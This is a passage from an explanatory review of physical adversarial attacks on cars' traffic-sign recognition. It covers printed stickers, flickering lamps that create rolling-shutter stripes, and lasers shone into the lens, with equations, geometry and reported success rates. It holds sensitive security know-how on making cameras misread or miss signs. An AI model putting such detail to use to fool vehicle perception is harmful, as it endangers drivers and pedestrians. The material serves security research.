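# Light attacks on a car's camera that do not depend on the traffic sign

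## How a car's camera reads a traffic sign and how a printed sticker misleads it

Traffic sign recognition is a driver-assistance function in which a camera behind the windscreen films the road and software finds the signs and works out what each one means. It is now common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence of it on the websites or in the manuals of at least 13 of the 15 leading car brands in the United States. Some cars only show the result to the driver, while others, including Teslas, can act on it. For about a decade, security researchers have looked for ways to make these systems misread signs. Most have altered the sign, but a smaller group has instead altered how the camera records light. Since this kind of attack never touches the sign, it might work on any sign, whatever its shape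 or meaning, but experiments only partly support this.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and an image classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Passersby could see the stickers, though most would take them for graffiti. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, shone an LED lamp on a stop sign without attaching anything to it. The lamp flickered faster than the eye can follow (the limit is somewhere between 50 and 90 flashes a second), so a driver saw a slightly brighter stop sign. The camera in the approaching car recorded coloured bands across the sign, and the classifier classified it as a priority road sign, which gives the driver the right of way.

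A sticker attack uses a printed pattern on a sign to make a model misread it. The lamp is a sensor-level attack, which works through how the camera records light rather than what the sign shows.

### From the sign to the driving decision

The perception stack is the chain from the camera sensor through image processing to the models that detect and classify objects, and on to the driving decision. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review), Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) sorted 42 security papers by the layer of this chain each concerns, and found attacks in every layer.

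A car's camera records the light that a traffic sign reflects. The sign's surface reflects some colours more than others, which is why a stop sign looks red. An attacker can change the surface with a sticker or a printed poster, or change the light that falls on it, which is called sign illumination. In sign illumination, the attacker's light reaches the camera only after the sign has reflected it.

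In lens injection, an attacker shines light, such as a laser, straight into the camera's lens, which adds to the picture without touching the sign. A strong enough beam saturates the sensor and blinds the camera. An attacker with access to the car can also alter the lens itself. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Juncheng Li, Frank Schmidt and Zico Kolter proposed putting a translucent dotted sticker on the lens instead of a sticker on the object. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), He, Zhuang and colleagues needed only small scratches. When a headlight or another bright point shines through a scratch, a streak crosses the image. The streak caused software that estimates distance from a single image to place vehicles up to 32% closer or 36% farther away.

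The image sensor behind the lens is a grid of cells that measure light but cannot tell colours apart. A colour filter covers each cell, usually in the Bayer pattern, which gives every block of four cells one red, one blue and two green filters. The electronics then turn each cell's charge into a number, one row after another, and attacks with flickering light exploit this order. Many car cameras also merge several successive exposures into one image to handle glare and shadow in the same scene, which is called temporal high dynamic range imaging, or temporal HDR.

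The image signal processor (ISP), a combination of hardware and software, turns the sensor's raw readings into a picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes a conventional ISP as correcting the sensor's bias, reconstructing full colour at each pixel from the sensor's colour mosaic, removing noise, rescaling the colours so that neutral surfaces look neutral, and compressing the range of brightness. Manufacturers do this differently, so an attacker who plans a colour cannot be sure which colour the model will receive. Kühr and colleagues found only four papers that attack this stage. Three of them concern image scaling, in which the attacker hides content that appears only once the software has shrunk the image. The same review describes a feedback loop that matters more for light attacks. Software reads the finished image to set the exposure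 and gain of later ones, so a bright lamp can also affect frames after the one that first records it.

The finished image goes to the detector, the model that finds a sign in the frame. Software cuts out the rectangle the detector marked, and the classifier, the model that identifies the sign, scores every class on its list. In Guo and colleagues' test system, that list held the 43 classes of a German benchmark. An attack may make the detector miss a sign (a hiding attack) or report one where none stands (an appearing attack), or it may only make the classifier mislabel the sign. Under the lamp, the detector still found the stop sign, but the classifier misidentified it. Someone with access to the car's computer could also change the pixels directly, but Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Invisible Perturbations* that such a person has simpler and more effective ways to do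 harm, such as tampering with the brakes.

A car that misreads a sign does not necessarily make a wrong manoeuvre. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, another review of the same kind, examined 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, drones and ground robots. They argue that a sensor error matters only if it persists through every later stage of the vehicle's processing. If a car merges its camera with other sensors, the false reading has to dominate the merged result. Tracking software, which follows an object over many frames, may filter out an intermittent error or smooth it into a steady one. Their analysis assumes separate modules for perception, planning and control, so it does not cover cars in which a single model does all three. Wang and colleagues found that cars on sale commonly store a sign's type and position once they have registered it, and keep them until they have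 driven past. To hide a stop sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign.

### Why a flash of light becomes a band

A rolling-shutter sensor exposes and reads its rows one after another. The camera that Guo and colleagues attacked comes from the reference design of Apollo, the self-driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, and has 1,088 rows. The top row collects light for the exposure time, say one millisecond, and the electronics then take 30 microseconds to read it out. Each later row goes through the same two steps 30 microseconds after the row above it, so its readout starts just as the previous one ends. In the notation of Sayles and colleagues, row *y* starts to collect light at *t*₀ + (*y* − 1)·*t*ᵣ and stops at *t*₀ + (*y* − 1)·*t*ᵣ + *t*ₑ, where *t*ᵣ is the readout time and *t*ₑ the exposure time. The bottom row starts nearly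 33 milliseconds after the top one, which at 30 frames a second is almost the whole interval between one picture and the next.

Under steady light, the delay between rows doesn't show in the picture. If a lamp flashes red for 0.3 milliseconds, rows that finished collecting light before the flash or started after it record none of it. Each row collects light for 1 millisecond and starts 30 microseconds after the previous one, so about 43 rows (1.3 milliseconds divided by 30 microseconds) are exposed during at least part of the flash. About 23 of them catch all of it and the rest catch a fraction, which produces a red band that is solid in the middle and fades at its upper and lower edges. The band is horizontal because all the cells in a row collect light at the same time, and its position depends on when the lamp fired. If the lamp lights only the sign, the band crosses only the sign. A rapid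 series of flashes in several colours produces a stack of bands in the image, while the eye averages the flashes into ordinary light.

A longer exposure weakens the effect. At four milliseconds, the same flash reaches about 143 rows but lasts for only 7.5% of each row's exposure time, down from 30% at the shorter exposure. The band becomes wider and fainter, and at still longer exposures the image comes close to what a global shutter would record.

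A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so the flash either evenly tints everything the lamp lights or misses the frame. CCD sensors, the older type, usually work this way. CMOS sensors are cheaper, but they read their cells line by line and need extra storage in each pixel to expose all rows together. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, the longer journal version of the lamp study, that rolling shutters remain common in vehicles because they balance cost and image quality, and name Tesla and Baidu Apollo as users.

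### Adversarial examples

A person still recognises a stop sign with coloured bands across it. Image models can fail on changes far slighter than that. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gives a wrong answer, and in the original, digital form of the idea the alteration is too small for people to notice. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, trace the research back to a method that searched for the smallest change that would work. Goodfellow and colleagues then found a one-step shortcut:

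*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*)

Here *x* is the image, *J* measures the model's error, and ∇*J* gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the error. The attacker shifts every pixel in that direction by the same small amount ε.

A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong answer, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only query the model and see its outputs. Researchers also use "black-box" for transfer attacks, in which the attacker works out the pattern on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the real one. A threat model is a full statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can do.

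### Robust Physical Perturbations

In 2017 researchers still disagreed about whether adversarial examples could survive outside the computer. Kurakin and colleagues had shown a year earlier that a classifier could misread printed ones through a smartphone camera. Lu and colleagues answered that such attacks did not easily withstand realistic changes of view. A car approaching a sign is a hard case, because distance and angle change with every frame, the background is out of the attacker's hands, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. Eykholt and colleagues built these difficulties into the calculation. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, looks for the pattern δ that minimises

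λ‖*M*·δ‖ + *NPS* + average over *i* of *J*( *f*(*xᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*M*·δ)), *y\** )

The first term keeps the pattern small, and the mask *M* confines it to chosen parts of the sign. *NPS*, a non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer would get wrong. The last term favours patterns that make the classifier *f* choose *y\**, the wrong class picked by the attacker. The images *xᵢ* are real photographs and synthetic variations that show the sign at many distances and angles and in varying light, and *Tᵢ* turns and stretches the pattern to fit each view. One pattern therefore has to produce the same wrong answer on average over all the views. The team shaped the mask to look like graffiti, which people expect on a road sign and ignore.

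They tested the altered signs from 15 fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet from the sign and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For some patterns they also drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming with a smartphone from the car, and classified every tenth frame. Their success rate is the share of views in which the classifier assigned the altered sign to the target class, counting only views where it read the clean sign correctly.

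| Pattern | Classifier's training data | Sign and target | Fixed positions | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | US signs | Stop, as Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Printed poster, arrow altered | US signs | Right Turn, as Stop | 73.3% | – |
| Graffiti stickers | US signs | Stop, as Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract-art stickers | US signs | Stop, as Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
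| Abstract-art stickers | German signs, with US stop signs | Stop, as Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

In the four positions where the attack on the Right Turn sign did not produce its target label, the classifier still gave a wrong answer (Yield or Added Lane), so the attack succeeded in every position as an untargeted attack.

The team achieved these high rates under favourable conditions. They had trained both classifiers and attacked them with full knowledge of their internals. They also cropped each sign out of the picture by hand, so no detector was involved. When they varied the crop at random, the abstract-art stickers produced the intended wrong answer an average of 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one, although the share of all wrong answers stayed at 90% and 100%. Lu and colleagues soon reported that the leading detectors of the time read the stickered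 signs correctly, and Eykholt's group replied with a version that attacked a detector. Commercial cars have proved harder still to fool. Wang and colleagues found no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations they tried.

Guo and colleagues define the misclassification rate differently, as the share of all frames in which the sign receives a wrong class, whether or not the classifier could read the clean sign from the same spot. Both teams' classifiers read the unaltered signs perfectly in the physical tests, so the two definitions give the same result there, but they would give different results with a weaker classifier or on a darker road. Guo and colleagues also measured whether the wrong answer stays the same from frame to frame, since a quick succession of "yield", "no entry" and "stop" is good evidence that the camera's readings are unreliable. They report the share of all frames that fall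 into the most common wrong class (or the target class, if there is one) and the entropy of the labels within 1.5-second windows, which is zero when every frame gets the same label and rises as the labels vary more. An older flicker method that they ran for comparison shows why these extra measures are needed. It produced wrong readings in 54.5% of frames, but its most common wrong class accounted for only 22.4% of frames.

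### Why the sticker belongs to its sign

Almost every term in the Robust Physical Perturbations formula refers to one particular sign. The images *xᵢ* show a stop sign, so the search fits the pattern to a red field with white letters. The mask follows that sign's face, and for the Right Turn sign the team drew a new one that covered only the arrow. The target *y\** has to be a class on the model's own list, which is why one classifier read the same stop sign as a speed limit of 45 and the other as 80. The same stickers on a yield sign might still confuse a classifier, but only by luck, because the calculation did not account for that sign. Li, Schmidt and Kolter also point out that the attacker has to alter each object separately, and that people who inspect the object can see the alteration. A sticker's effect is also fixed once it is up, as Sayles and colleagues note, whereas an attacker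 can reprogram a lamp or set it to a steady glow.

A lamp removes part of this dependence, because its bands come from the timing of the sensor and would appear on any surface it lights. But the attacker has much less freedom than with a printer, since the pattern can consist only of horizontal, translucent stripes in a limited set of colours. Guo and colleagues still had to find stripes that would change a particular classifier's output from "stop" to "priority road". They used images of the same stop sign, with and without the lamp, and that classifier's scores, much as Eykholt and colleagues had done to design their stickers.

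## What image formation implies about independence from the sign

An equation for the light that a single pixel records shows which parts of a flickering-light attack depend on the sign and which don't.

### The pixel equation

Sayles and colleagues derived the equation for a rolling shutter under changing light, and Guo and colleagues applied it separately to the red, green and blue channels. In one channel, the pixel in column *x* and row *y* reads

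*I*(*x*, *y*) = ρ · ∫ *R*(*x*, *y*) · (α + β·*f*(*t*)) d*t*, from *t* = *s*(*y*) to *t* = *s*(*y*) + *t*ₑ

- ρ is the sensor's gain, the factor that converts collected light into a number.
- *R*(*x*, *y*) is the share of the light in this channel that the surface at that point sends towards the camera. Both teams call it the texture of the scene.
- α is the strength of the ambient light, such as daylight, and β is the strength of the lamp at full power.
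- *f*(*t*) is the lamp's setting at time *t*, from 0 (off) to 1 (full power).
- *s*(*y*) is the moment when row *y* starts to collect light, and *t*ₑ is the exposure time.

The surface stays the same during the exposure, so *R* comes out of the integral and the reading splits into two parts:

*I*(*x*, *y*) = ρ·*t*ₑ·*R*(*x*, *y*)·α + ρ·*t*ₑ·*R*(*x*, *y*)·β·*g*(*y*)

Here *g*(*y*) is the average of *f*(*t*) over the time when row *y* was collecting light. The first part is the picture the camera would take in daylight. The second is the picture it would take by the lamp alone at full power, with each row dimmed by *g*(*y*). The bands are the pattern in *g*, which does not depend on *R*, so a lamp produces the same sequence of bright and dark rows on a stop sign as on a garage door.

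The same holds for a laser shone into the camera. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the number of rows one pulse reaches, based on the exposure time, the pulse length and the delay between rows. Its predictions closely matched recordings from two cameras. The formula includes no term for the scene, although the scene's brightness influences the exposure time the camera sets.

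The equation describes the light the sensor collects, before the ISP processes the readings. Sayles and colleagues had to add a correction for the way cameras compress bright values. They also added random colour errors, partly because red light from a lamp leaks into the green and blue channels. These steps change how strong a band looks and its colour, but not which rows it covers.

### Reflected light and added light

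In sign illumination, *R* multiplies the attacker's light, so a red surface returns little of a blue flash. In lens injection the light never meets the sign, and the same reasoning gives a different sum:

*I*(*x*, *y*) = ρ·*t*ₑ·( *R*(*x*, *y*)·α + *L*·*h*(*x*, *y*)·*g*(*y*) ), up to the sensor's maximum

*L* is the strength of the beam and *h*(*x*, *y*) describes how the lens spreads it over the sensor. Köhler and colleagues treated the beam the same way in their simulations, laying recorded laser patterns over driving footage regardless of what the footage showed.

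An example with invented but plausible numbers shows the difference. Suppose red paint reflects half of the red light and a twentieth of the green and blue, white paint reflects four fifths of all three, and a blue lamp is as strong as the blue part of daylight. The injected beam is set to affect the white letters as much as the lamp does. Readings are given in the order red, green, blue.

| Surface | Daylight only | Blue light reflected by the sign | Blue light sent into the lens |
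|---|---|---|---|
| Red field | 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.85 |
| White letters | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80, 1.60 | 0.80, 0.80, 1.60 |

Reflected light turns the sign's letters blue and leaves the field red, while injected light turns the field violet as well. Injected light can also wash the letters out, whereas a band of reflected light keeps their outline within each row. In daylight, the letters are 16 times as bright as the field in the blue channel. Reflected light doubles both, so the ratio stays at 16. Injected light adds the same amount to both, which lowers the ratio to 1.9, or to 1.2 if the sensor can't record anything above 1 and the letters stop there. A stronger beam pushes both to the maximum, leaving nothing of the sign in the affected rows.

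Experiments with projectors have shown the same limit. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected 27 colours in turn onto a surface, recorded how each one appeared on camera and fitted a model to the results. They report that most projections on a stop sign look reddish, and that a projector can produce far fewer colours there than a printed sticker, which can be black or white.

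Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, give a fuller version of the reflected-light equation. They replace the single *R* for each channel with a grid of nine numbers for each point on the object, showing how much of each projected colour reaches each camera channel, and add a fixed amount for background light. This lets them calculate every colour a point could take on under the projector. The range is wide for cloth and rough surfaces, but narrow for a bright red shirt, whose red reading is already near its maximum, and for an apple, which is shiny. They conclude that an attack's success depends on the object and that a better algorithm cannot remove this limit, because it comes from the optics.

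In any row, the lamp can raise a reading by at most the ratio β/α, whatever the sign's paint. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, a 2,000-lumen office projector delivers 2,000 lux (a measure of light per area) when it fills one square metre, while a sunny day provides about 18,000. Such a projector would brighten a sign by 11% at most. In direct sunlight, which Guo and colleagues put at over 100,000 lux, the limit would be about 2%. A single *R* also doesn't account for the reflective sheeting on real signs, which sends light back in preferred directions. Guo and colleagues suspect that this reduced how much of their lamp's light reached a distant camera from such a sign.

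Lens injection avoids the sign's paint but has other limits. Köhler and colleagues describe how, in bright surroundings, a steady blinding beam ruins one part of the picture and does much less damage away from it, so *h* is far from even and the sign's position in the frame matters. A strong beam also makes the camera shorten its exposure, which darkens the whole scene, including rows the beam missed. Exposure times vary widely even without an attack. One surveillance camera tested by Köhler's group set its exposure to 32 microseconds on a sunny day and 200 on a cloudy one, both far shorter than the 1 millisecond Guo and colleagues used on the road.

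### What "sign-agnostic" can mean

"Sign-agnostic" describes these attacks but is not an established technical term. The closest published terms concern other kinds of independence. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) compares optical attacks by whether the attacker needs access to the model that receives the picture, has to place a pattern on an object or on part of the image, or must synchronise exactly with the camera. Blinding a camera requires none of these, and only some versions of rolling-shutter attacks require them. The paper's own attack uses pulsed light to make the separate exposures of a temporal HDR camera inconsistent, and it needs neither access to the model nor an object to aim at.

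Independence from the sign could mean that the mechanism works without any knowledge of the sign, that one signal causes errors on many signs, or that the error is the same whatever the sign. An attack can have one of these properties without the others.

| | Sign illumination | Lens injection |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism needs no knowledge of the sign | True of where the bands fall. Their colour and strength depend on the paint. | True until the sensor saturates or the exposure changes |
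| One signal works on many signs | Possible, though the same light changes each sign differently | Possible, and the added light is the same for each sign |
| The error is the same for all signs | Only if the bands push many signs towards one class | Certain if the beam hides the scene, otherwise up to the classifier |

Guo and colleagues ran a baseline that shows that the first property achieves little alone. They lit the stop sign so that coloured stripes appeared at random. The stripes showed up in the picture, because the mechanism works on any surface, but the classifier almost never misread the sign.

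The practical meaning of "many signs" also differs between the routes. He and colleagues sort physical attacks by where the disturbance sits. A change to the scene affects every car that passes, while a change to the front of a camera, such as the scratches they use, travels with one car. A lamp beside a stop sign affects only that sign, so a signal that works on many signs saves the attacker from designing a new one for the next junction. A scratch or sticker on the lens is there for every sign the car passes, so it has to work on many signs to be of much use.

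### How many bands fit on a sign

The amount of detail that flickering light can put on a sign depends on geometry and exposure. The camera that Guo and colleagues attacked has a 12 mm lens and a sensor with 1,088 rows over a height of 3.26 mm, or 334 rows per millimetre. A sign of height *H* at distance *Z* covers

*N* = 12 mm × (*H* / *Z*) × 334 rows per mm

A sign 0.75 m high at a distance of 20 m makes an image 0.45 mm high on the sensor, which is about 150 rows. At 30 microseconds a row, the shutter takes 4.5 milliseconds to pass over the sign. With an exposure of 1 millisecond, even the briefest flash reaches about 33 rows, so two flashes less than 33 rows apart overlap. The sign therefore has room for 150/33, or four to five, distinct bands. With an exposure of 4 milliseconds, each flash reaches about 133 rows, and the sign has room for only one band.

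Guo and colleagues' camera could see the whole sign at distances between 10 and 32 m. Over that range the count changes as follows:

| Distance | Rows on the sign | Bands at 1 ms | Bands at 2 ms | Bands at 4 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 300 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 20 m | 150 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 32 m | 94 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

A count below one means the whole sign takes on nearly the same tint, with at most a gradual change from top to bottom. Uniform light does little harm; Gnanasambandam and colleagues note that most classifiers cope with an even increase in brightness.

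The only property of the sign that affects the number of bands is its height. Colour, wording and shape don't matter, though an inverted triangle gives the lower bands less surface to appear on. The camera matters more than the sign. A 6 mm lens, which takes in a wider view, would halve every number in the table, and Guo and colleagues did find that their attack weakened as they fitted shorter lenses to a second camera. A very short exposure would increase the number of bands. At 200 microseconds, a sign 20 m away would have room for about 22.

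Guo and colleagues' indoor tests, on a model road at one-tenth scale, allow a rough check of how many bands the attack needs. With an exposure of 4 milliseconds, the attack did not produce its target class at any distance. At 2 milliseconds, it worked well only when the sign was closer than the equivalent of 17.5 m, where the table's formula gives 2.6 bands. The attack therefore seems to need somewhat more than two bands, but this is only a loose rule. At 1.3 milliseconds, it still worked at the far end of the range, where the formula gives about 2.3 bands, yet it failed with the same number of bands at 4 milliseconds and 10 m. Something besides the number of bands must matter, perhaps the overall brightness of the picture, which rises with exposure time.

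### What reaches the classifier

Before the detector's crop reaches the classifier, software resizes it to a fixed number of pixels. *DARTS* (2018), a study of attacks on sign recognition, used the images of the German sign benchmark at 32 by 32 pixels. At that size, the 150 sensor rows covering a sign 20 m away shrink to 32, so about five merge into each. A band 33 rows high still takes up seven of the 32, so at an exposure of 1 millisecond the attacker loses little to resizing. At 32 microseconds the sensor could record about 140 separate bands on the same sign, but resizing would remove most of that detail. Sayles and colleagues saw this effect with a phone camera, where 12 sensor rows merged into one, so they held each lamp setting for 12 rows because faster changes would have averaged out.

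The crop also moves up the picture as the car approaches the sign. Suppose the road is flat, the camera points straight ahead and the centre of the sign is 0.9 m higher than the camera. The sign then occupies rows 384 to 478, counted from the top of the picture, at 32 m, rows 289 to 439 at 20 m, and rows 33 to 334 at 10 m. If a lamp produces a band that stays at row 420 in every frame, the band crosses the sign 38% of the way down at 32 m and 87% of the way down at 20 m. At 10 m it falls below the sign. At 50 km/h the car covers the distance from 32 m to 10 m in 1.6 seconds, or about 48 frames, and the classifier receives a different pattern in almost every frame.

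An attack can therefore be independent of the sign and still depend heavily on the situation. To hold a pattern still on the sign, the attacker has to know where the car is, how its camera is positioned and when each frame starts. Guo and colleagues compared a lamp that followed the car's movement with one set up for a single position. The classifier gave the target class in 83% of frames with the first lamp and 35% with the second. Shining a beam into the lens has the same difficulty. The beam produces bands over the whole height of the frame, but the crop takes a different slice of them each time, and Köhler and colleagues note that the bands scroll unless the laser's frequency is a whole multiple of the frame rate.

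### Why one disturbance can mislead a classifier about many images

For one signal to work on many signs, the classifier has to respond to it in a similar way each time. Research on universal perturbations shows that image classifiers often do respond like that. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern *v*, with one number for each pixel and channel, that they could add to any photograph *x*. It had to meet two conditions:

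‖*v*‖ ≤ ξ and P( *k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here *k*(*x*) is the classifier's answer for image *x*. The first condition keeps the pattern smaller than a limit ξ. The second requires the pattern to change the answer for all but a share δ of images. To find such a pattern, the team went through a set of photographs one by one. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an answer, they computed the smallest extra change that would succeed, added it to the pattern and scaled the result back if it exceeded ξ.

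They did this for six networks trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. No pixel changed by more than 10 steps, on a scale where the brightest value in a typical photograph is about 250. The patterns changed the answer for 78% to 94% of 50,000 test images that were not used to compute them. For one network, a pattern computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one for each kind of object, changed more than 30% of the answers.

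A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class, and every image has a shortest route out of its region. The team computed these routes for a large number of images and found that most of them lie close to a small set of shared directions. A push that carries one image across its boundary can therefore carry other images across theirs. In a test on one network, a random push of a given size changed 10% of the answers. A random push of the same size, restricted to the 100 most widely shared directions, changed 38%, and the optimised pattern changed 85%.

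*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) gave the idea a mathematical form. It first assumes that the boundaries are flat near each image. If the shortest routes across them span only *m* directions in a space of *d* dimensions, the length a universal push needs grows with √*m*, while the length random noise needs grows with √*d*. For a linear classifier (one whose boundaries are all flat) with the 43 classes of the German benchmark, *m* is at most 42. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so *d* is 3,072. The square roots are about 6.5 and 55, though the theorem's constant factors would narrow that gap.

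In deep networks *m* is usually larger than the number of classes, so flat boundaries don't fully explain how easily one pattern fools them. The team's second explanation is that the boundary curves towards the image along certain directions that many images share, so a smaller change is enough to cross it. They proved that small universal patterns exist when there are such directions, and found that deep networks have them.

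These results apply only partly to light. With lens injection, the beam adds the same light to the image whatever the sign, so it comes close to the *x* + *v* of the definition until the sensor saturates. With sign illumination, the change is proportional to *R*, so the same lamp changes a yellow sign and a blue one differently. In both cases the pattern shifts from frame to frame as the crop moves, which the definition doesn't allow for. The theorem for flat boundaries guarantees only that either adding *v* or subtracting it will change the answer, and a lamp can only add light.

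The largest restriction is the shape of the pattern. Flickering light gives each row one colour, so on an image with 32 rows the attacker controls at most 96 numbers, while a universal perturbation could use all 3,072. Guo and colleagues used 5 to 10 stripes, or at most 30 numbers, in the version of their attack that only queried the model. The theory doesn't guarantee that any of the shared directions looks like horizontal stripes. But the bands can be far stronger than a universal perturbation of 10 steps. Sayles and colleagues dropped the size limit from their calculation because people can't see the flicker.

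Printed stickers can be universal too, so sticker attacks are not always specific to one sign. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) overlaid the outlines of a stop, a yield and a merge sign and kept the area common to all three. Within that area, they tried plain black or white rectangles in every position and chose the position where the classifier gave the most confident wrong answers on average. With one or two rectangles in the same place on each sign, the classifier misread all three signs in almost every combination of colours.

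The most effective single black rectangle was large, at 40% by 50% of the sign's size, so it may have worked partly by covering the sign. Etim and Szefer edited Street View pictures of three signs and tested one classifier, so their result shows that such stickers are possible but gives little evidence of how often they would work on a road.

### Whether independence costs the attacker control

An attacker who ignores the sign may have to give up choosing which wrong answer results. Suppose the attacker wants one signal to produce a chosen answer on every sign in a group, and the signal is judged by the sign on which it does worst. Adding another sign to the group can lower the best achievable result but never raise it. This follows from logic alone, so it holds for stickers, lamps and lasers, but the loss could be large, small or zero.

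Several findings suggest that the loss is real. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes universal patterns as harder to generate than patterns for a single image, because they have to work on many images and models. With flickering light, the classes an attacker can produce depend on the object. Sayles and colleagues found that they couldn't pick a target class at random and had to search for classes that the stripes tended to produce. In their simulations, a coffee mug became a perfume bottle in 99% of views. The best target for a rifle was a bow, at 76%, and a teddy bear could become a tennis ball. The target classes for these objects have little in common. Guo and colleagues also found that each traffic sign had its own set of reachable classes. An attacker who wanted every sign to read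 "priority road" would need that class to be reachable from every sign.

Other attacks depend less on the sign. A beam that saturates the whole picture produces the same result whatever the sign, because the sign is no longer visible. The attacker can reliably cause that one result but no other, and a blinded camera is easy to notice. An attacker can also build a universal pattern that pushes a network toward a class of their choice. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) found that networks given such patterns settled on the target class at an earlier stage of processing than normal, and attributed this to strong features in the pattern that outweigh those of the original image.

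Errors can converge on the same labels even when an attack has no target. In the 2016 experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, images from most of the 1,000 classes ended up in a few "dominant labels" that the team had not chosen. The team suspects that these labels occupy large regions of the image space. Etim and Szefer's classifier similarly mistook the altered signs most often for a pedestrian crossing sign. They treated the model as a black box and could not say why.

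A projected picture is the clearest counterexample. Köhler and colleagues mention earlier work that projected images of objects directly into a camera's lens. Someone who can do that with a picture of a speed limit sign can choose which sign the camera records without knowing about any real sign nearby.

An attacker's control therefore depends on how much detail they can put into the picture and how far it outweighs what is already there. Flickering light adds little detail. At 20 m and an exposure of 1 millisecond, it produces four or five blurred bands, and the paint restricts their colours if the light has to reflect off the sign. Most of what the classifier receives still comes from the sign, so the attacker has to know the sign to work out which bands will change the answer, and to which class. Without that knowledge, they might still cause some wrong answer. Injected light depends less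 on the sign because the beam can drown out the lettering, but its bands are just as coarse. Köhler and colleagues also assumed that the attacker gets no feedback from the camera, so the bands land at random heights and the attacker can't aim at a particular object.

This argument is inferred from the equation and from results on other kinds of disturbance, not measured directly. The flicker experiments can't settle it, because the teams computed their signals from pictures of the particular object they were attacking. They do show how much an attack loses when the attacker knows the sign but not the camera's timing. When Guo and colleagues optimised their bands to work at any height on the stop sign, the calculation produced some wrong answer in 87% of cases. When they assumed that the lamp was synchronised with the camera, it produced the chosen wrong answer every time. To measure the effect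 of not knowing the sign, someone would have to fix one signal in advance, shine it on many different signs and record which wrong answers each sign produced.

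## Experiments that disturb the camera itself

A 2021 laser study by Köhler and colleagues comes closest to testing an attack that does not depend on the sign. They fixed their bands of light in advance, without regard to the objects the bands would cross, and counted how many objects a detector then stopped detecting. However, they counted objects of every kind and did not examine which wrong labels signs received. Later teams have put a coloured band over a traffic light, made a camera's successive exposures inconsistent with one another, marked the lens, and interfered with the camera's circuits. None of these attacks alters the sign. Few of the experiments measured signs separately, so much of what they imply for signs is inference.

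### Laser bands over street scenes

Köhler's group first checked that ordinary cameras record the bands. They put a printed picture of a busy intersection in front of eight cameras and filmed it with and without a flickering laser pointed at the lens. Seven had rolling shutters, among them a webcam, an iPhone 7 and several home security cameras, and all seven recorded bands. The eighth, an industrial CCD camera with a global shutter, did not. The equipment cost less than $90.

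The team simulated the attack to estimate its effect on driving software. They recorded the laser's bands with a surveillance camera in a dark enclosure, then laid randomly chosen recordings over frames from 50 driving videos and 25 surveillance videos. They ran two object detectors, the fast SSD and the slower but more accurate Faster R-CNN, on the resulting set of about 7 million altered frames. An object counted as hidden if no box in the altered frame matched its original box. Two boxes matched if they shared more than half of the total area they covered together.

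The way the light was spread over the picture made a large difference. The team compared settings that lit the same total area, from one band in every second frame to 15 narrow bands in every frame. Narrow bands hid the most objects, and small objects were affected most. With the camera's exposure set for a cloudy day (200 microseconds), 15 bands hid 82% of the objects from SSD and 51% from Faster R-CNN. With the longest laser pulses, the figures reached 90% and 65%. The team's headline figure is 75%. Longer pulses hid more objects but did not noticeably increase the number that the detectors misplaced or invented.

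A distant sign is a small object, so the result suggests that sign detection is vulnerable too. It is also the best evidence so far that one kind of signal, chosen without regard to the scene, can make detectors fail on many different things. But the overlay leaves out the camera's own reactions, and the team says it can't rule out that a real camera would shorten its exposure or refocus when the laser hits it. In bright daylight, a weak laser may not show up. At dusk, much longer exposures remove the fine detail that harmed detection most.

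The bands are harder to detect than a blinding beam. Köhler's group tested a simple alarm that compares each frame with the one before it, with the threshold set so that it never flagged a normal frame. The alarm caught every blinding attack, but it caught only 6.55% of the banded frames even in the case least favourable to the attacker.

### A coloured band over a traffic light

In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) wanted the detector to find the traffic light as usual but the classifier to get its colour wrong. Hiding the light would be of little use, because a car with a detailed map has the locations of the lights and can slow down if one seems to be missing.

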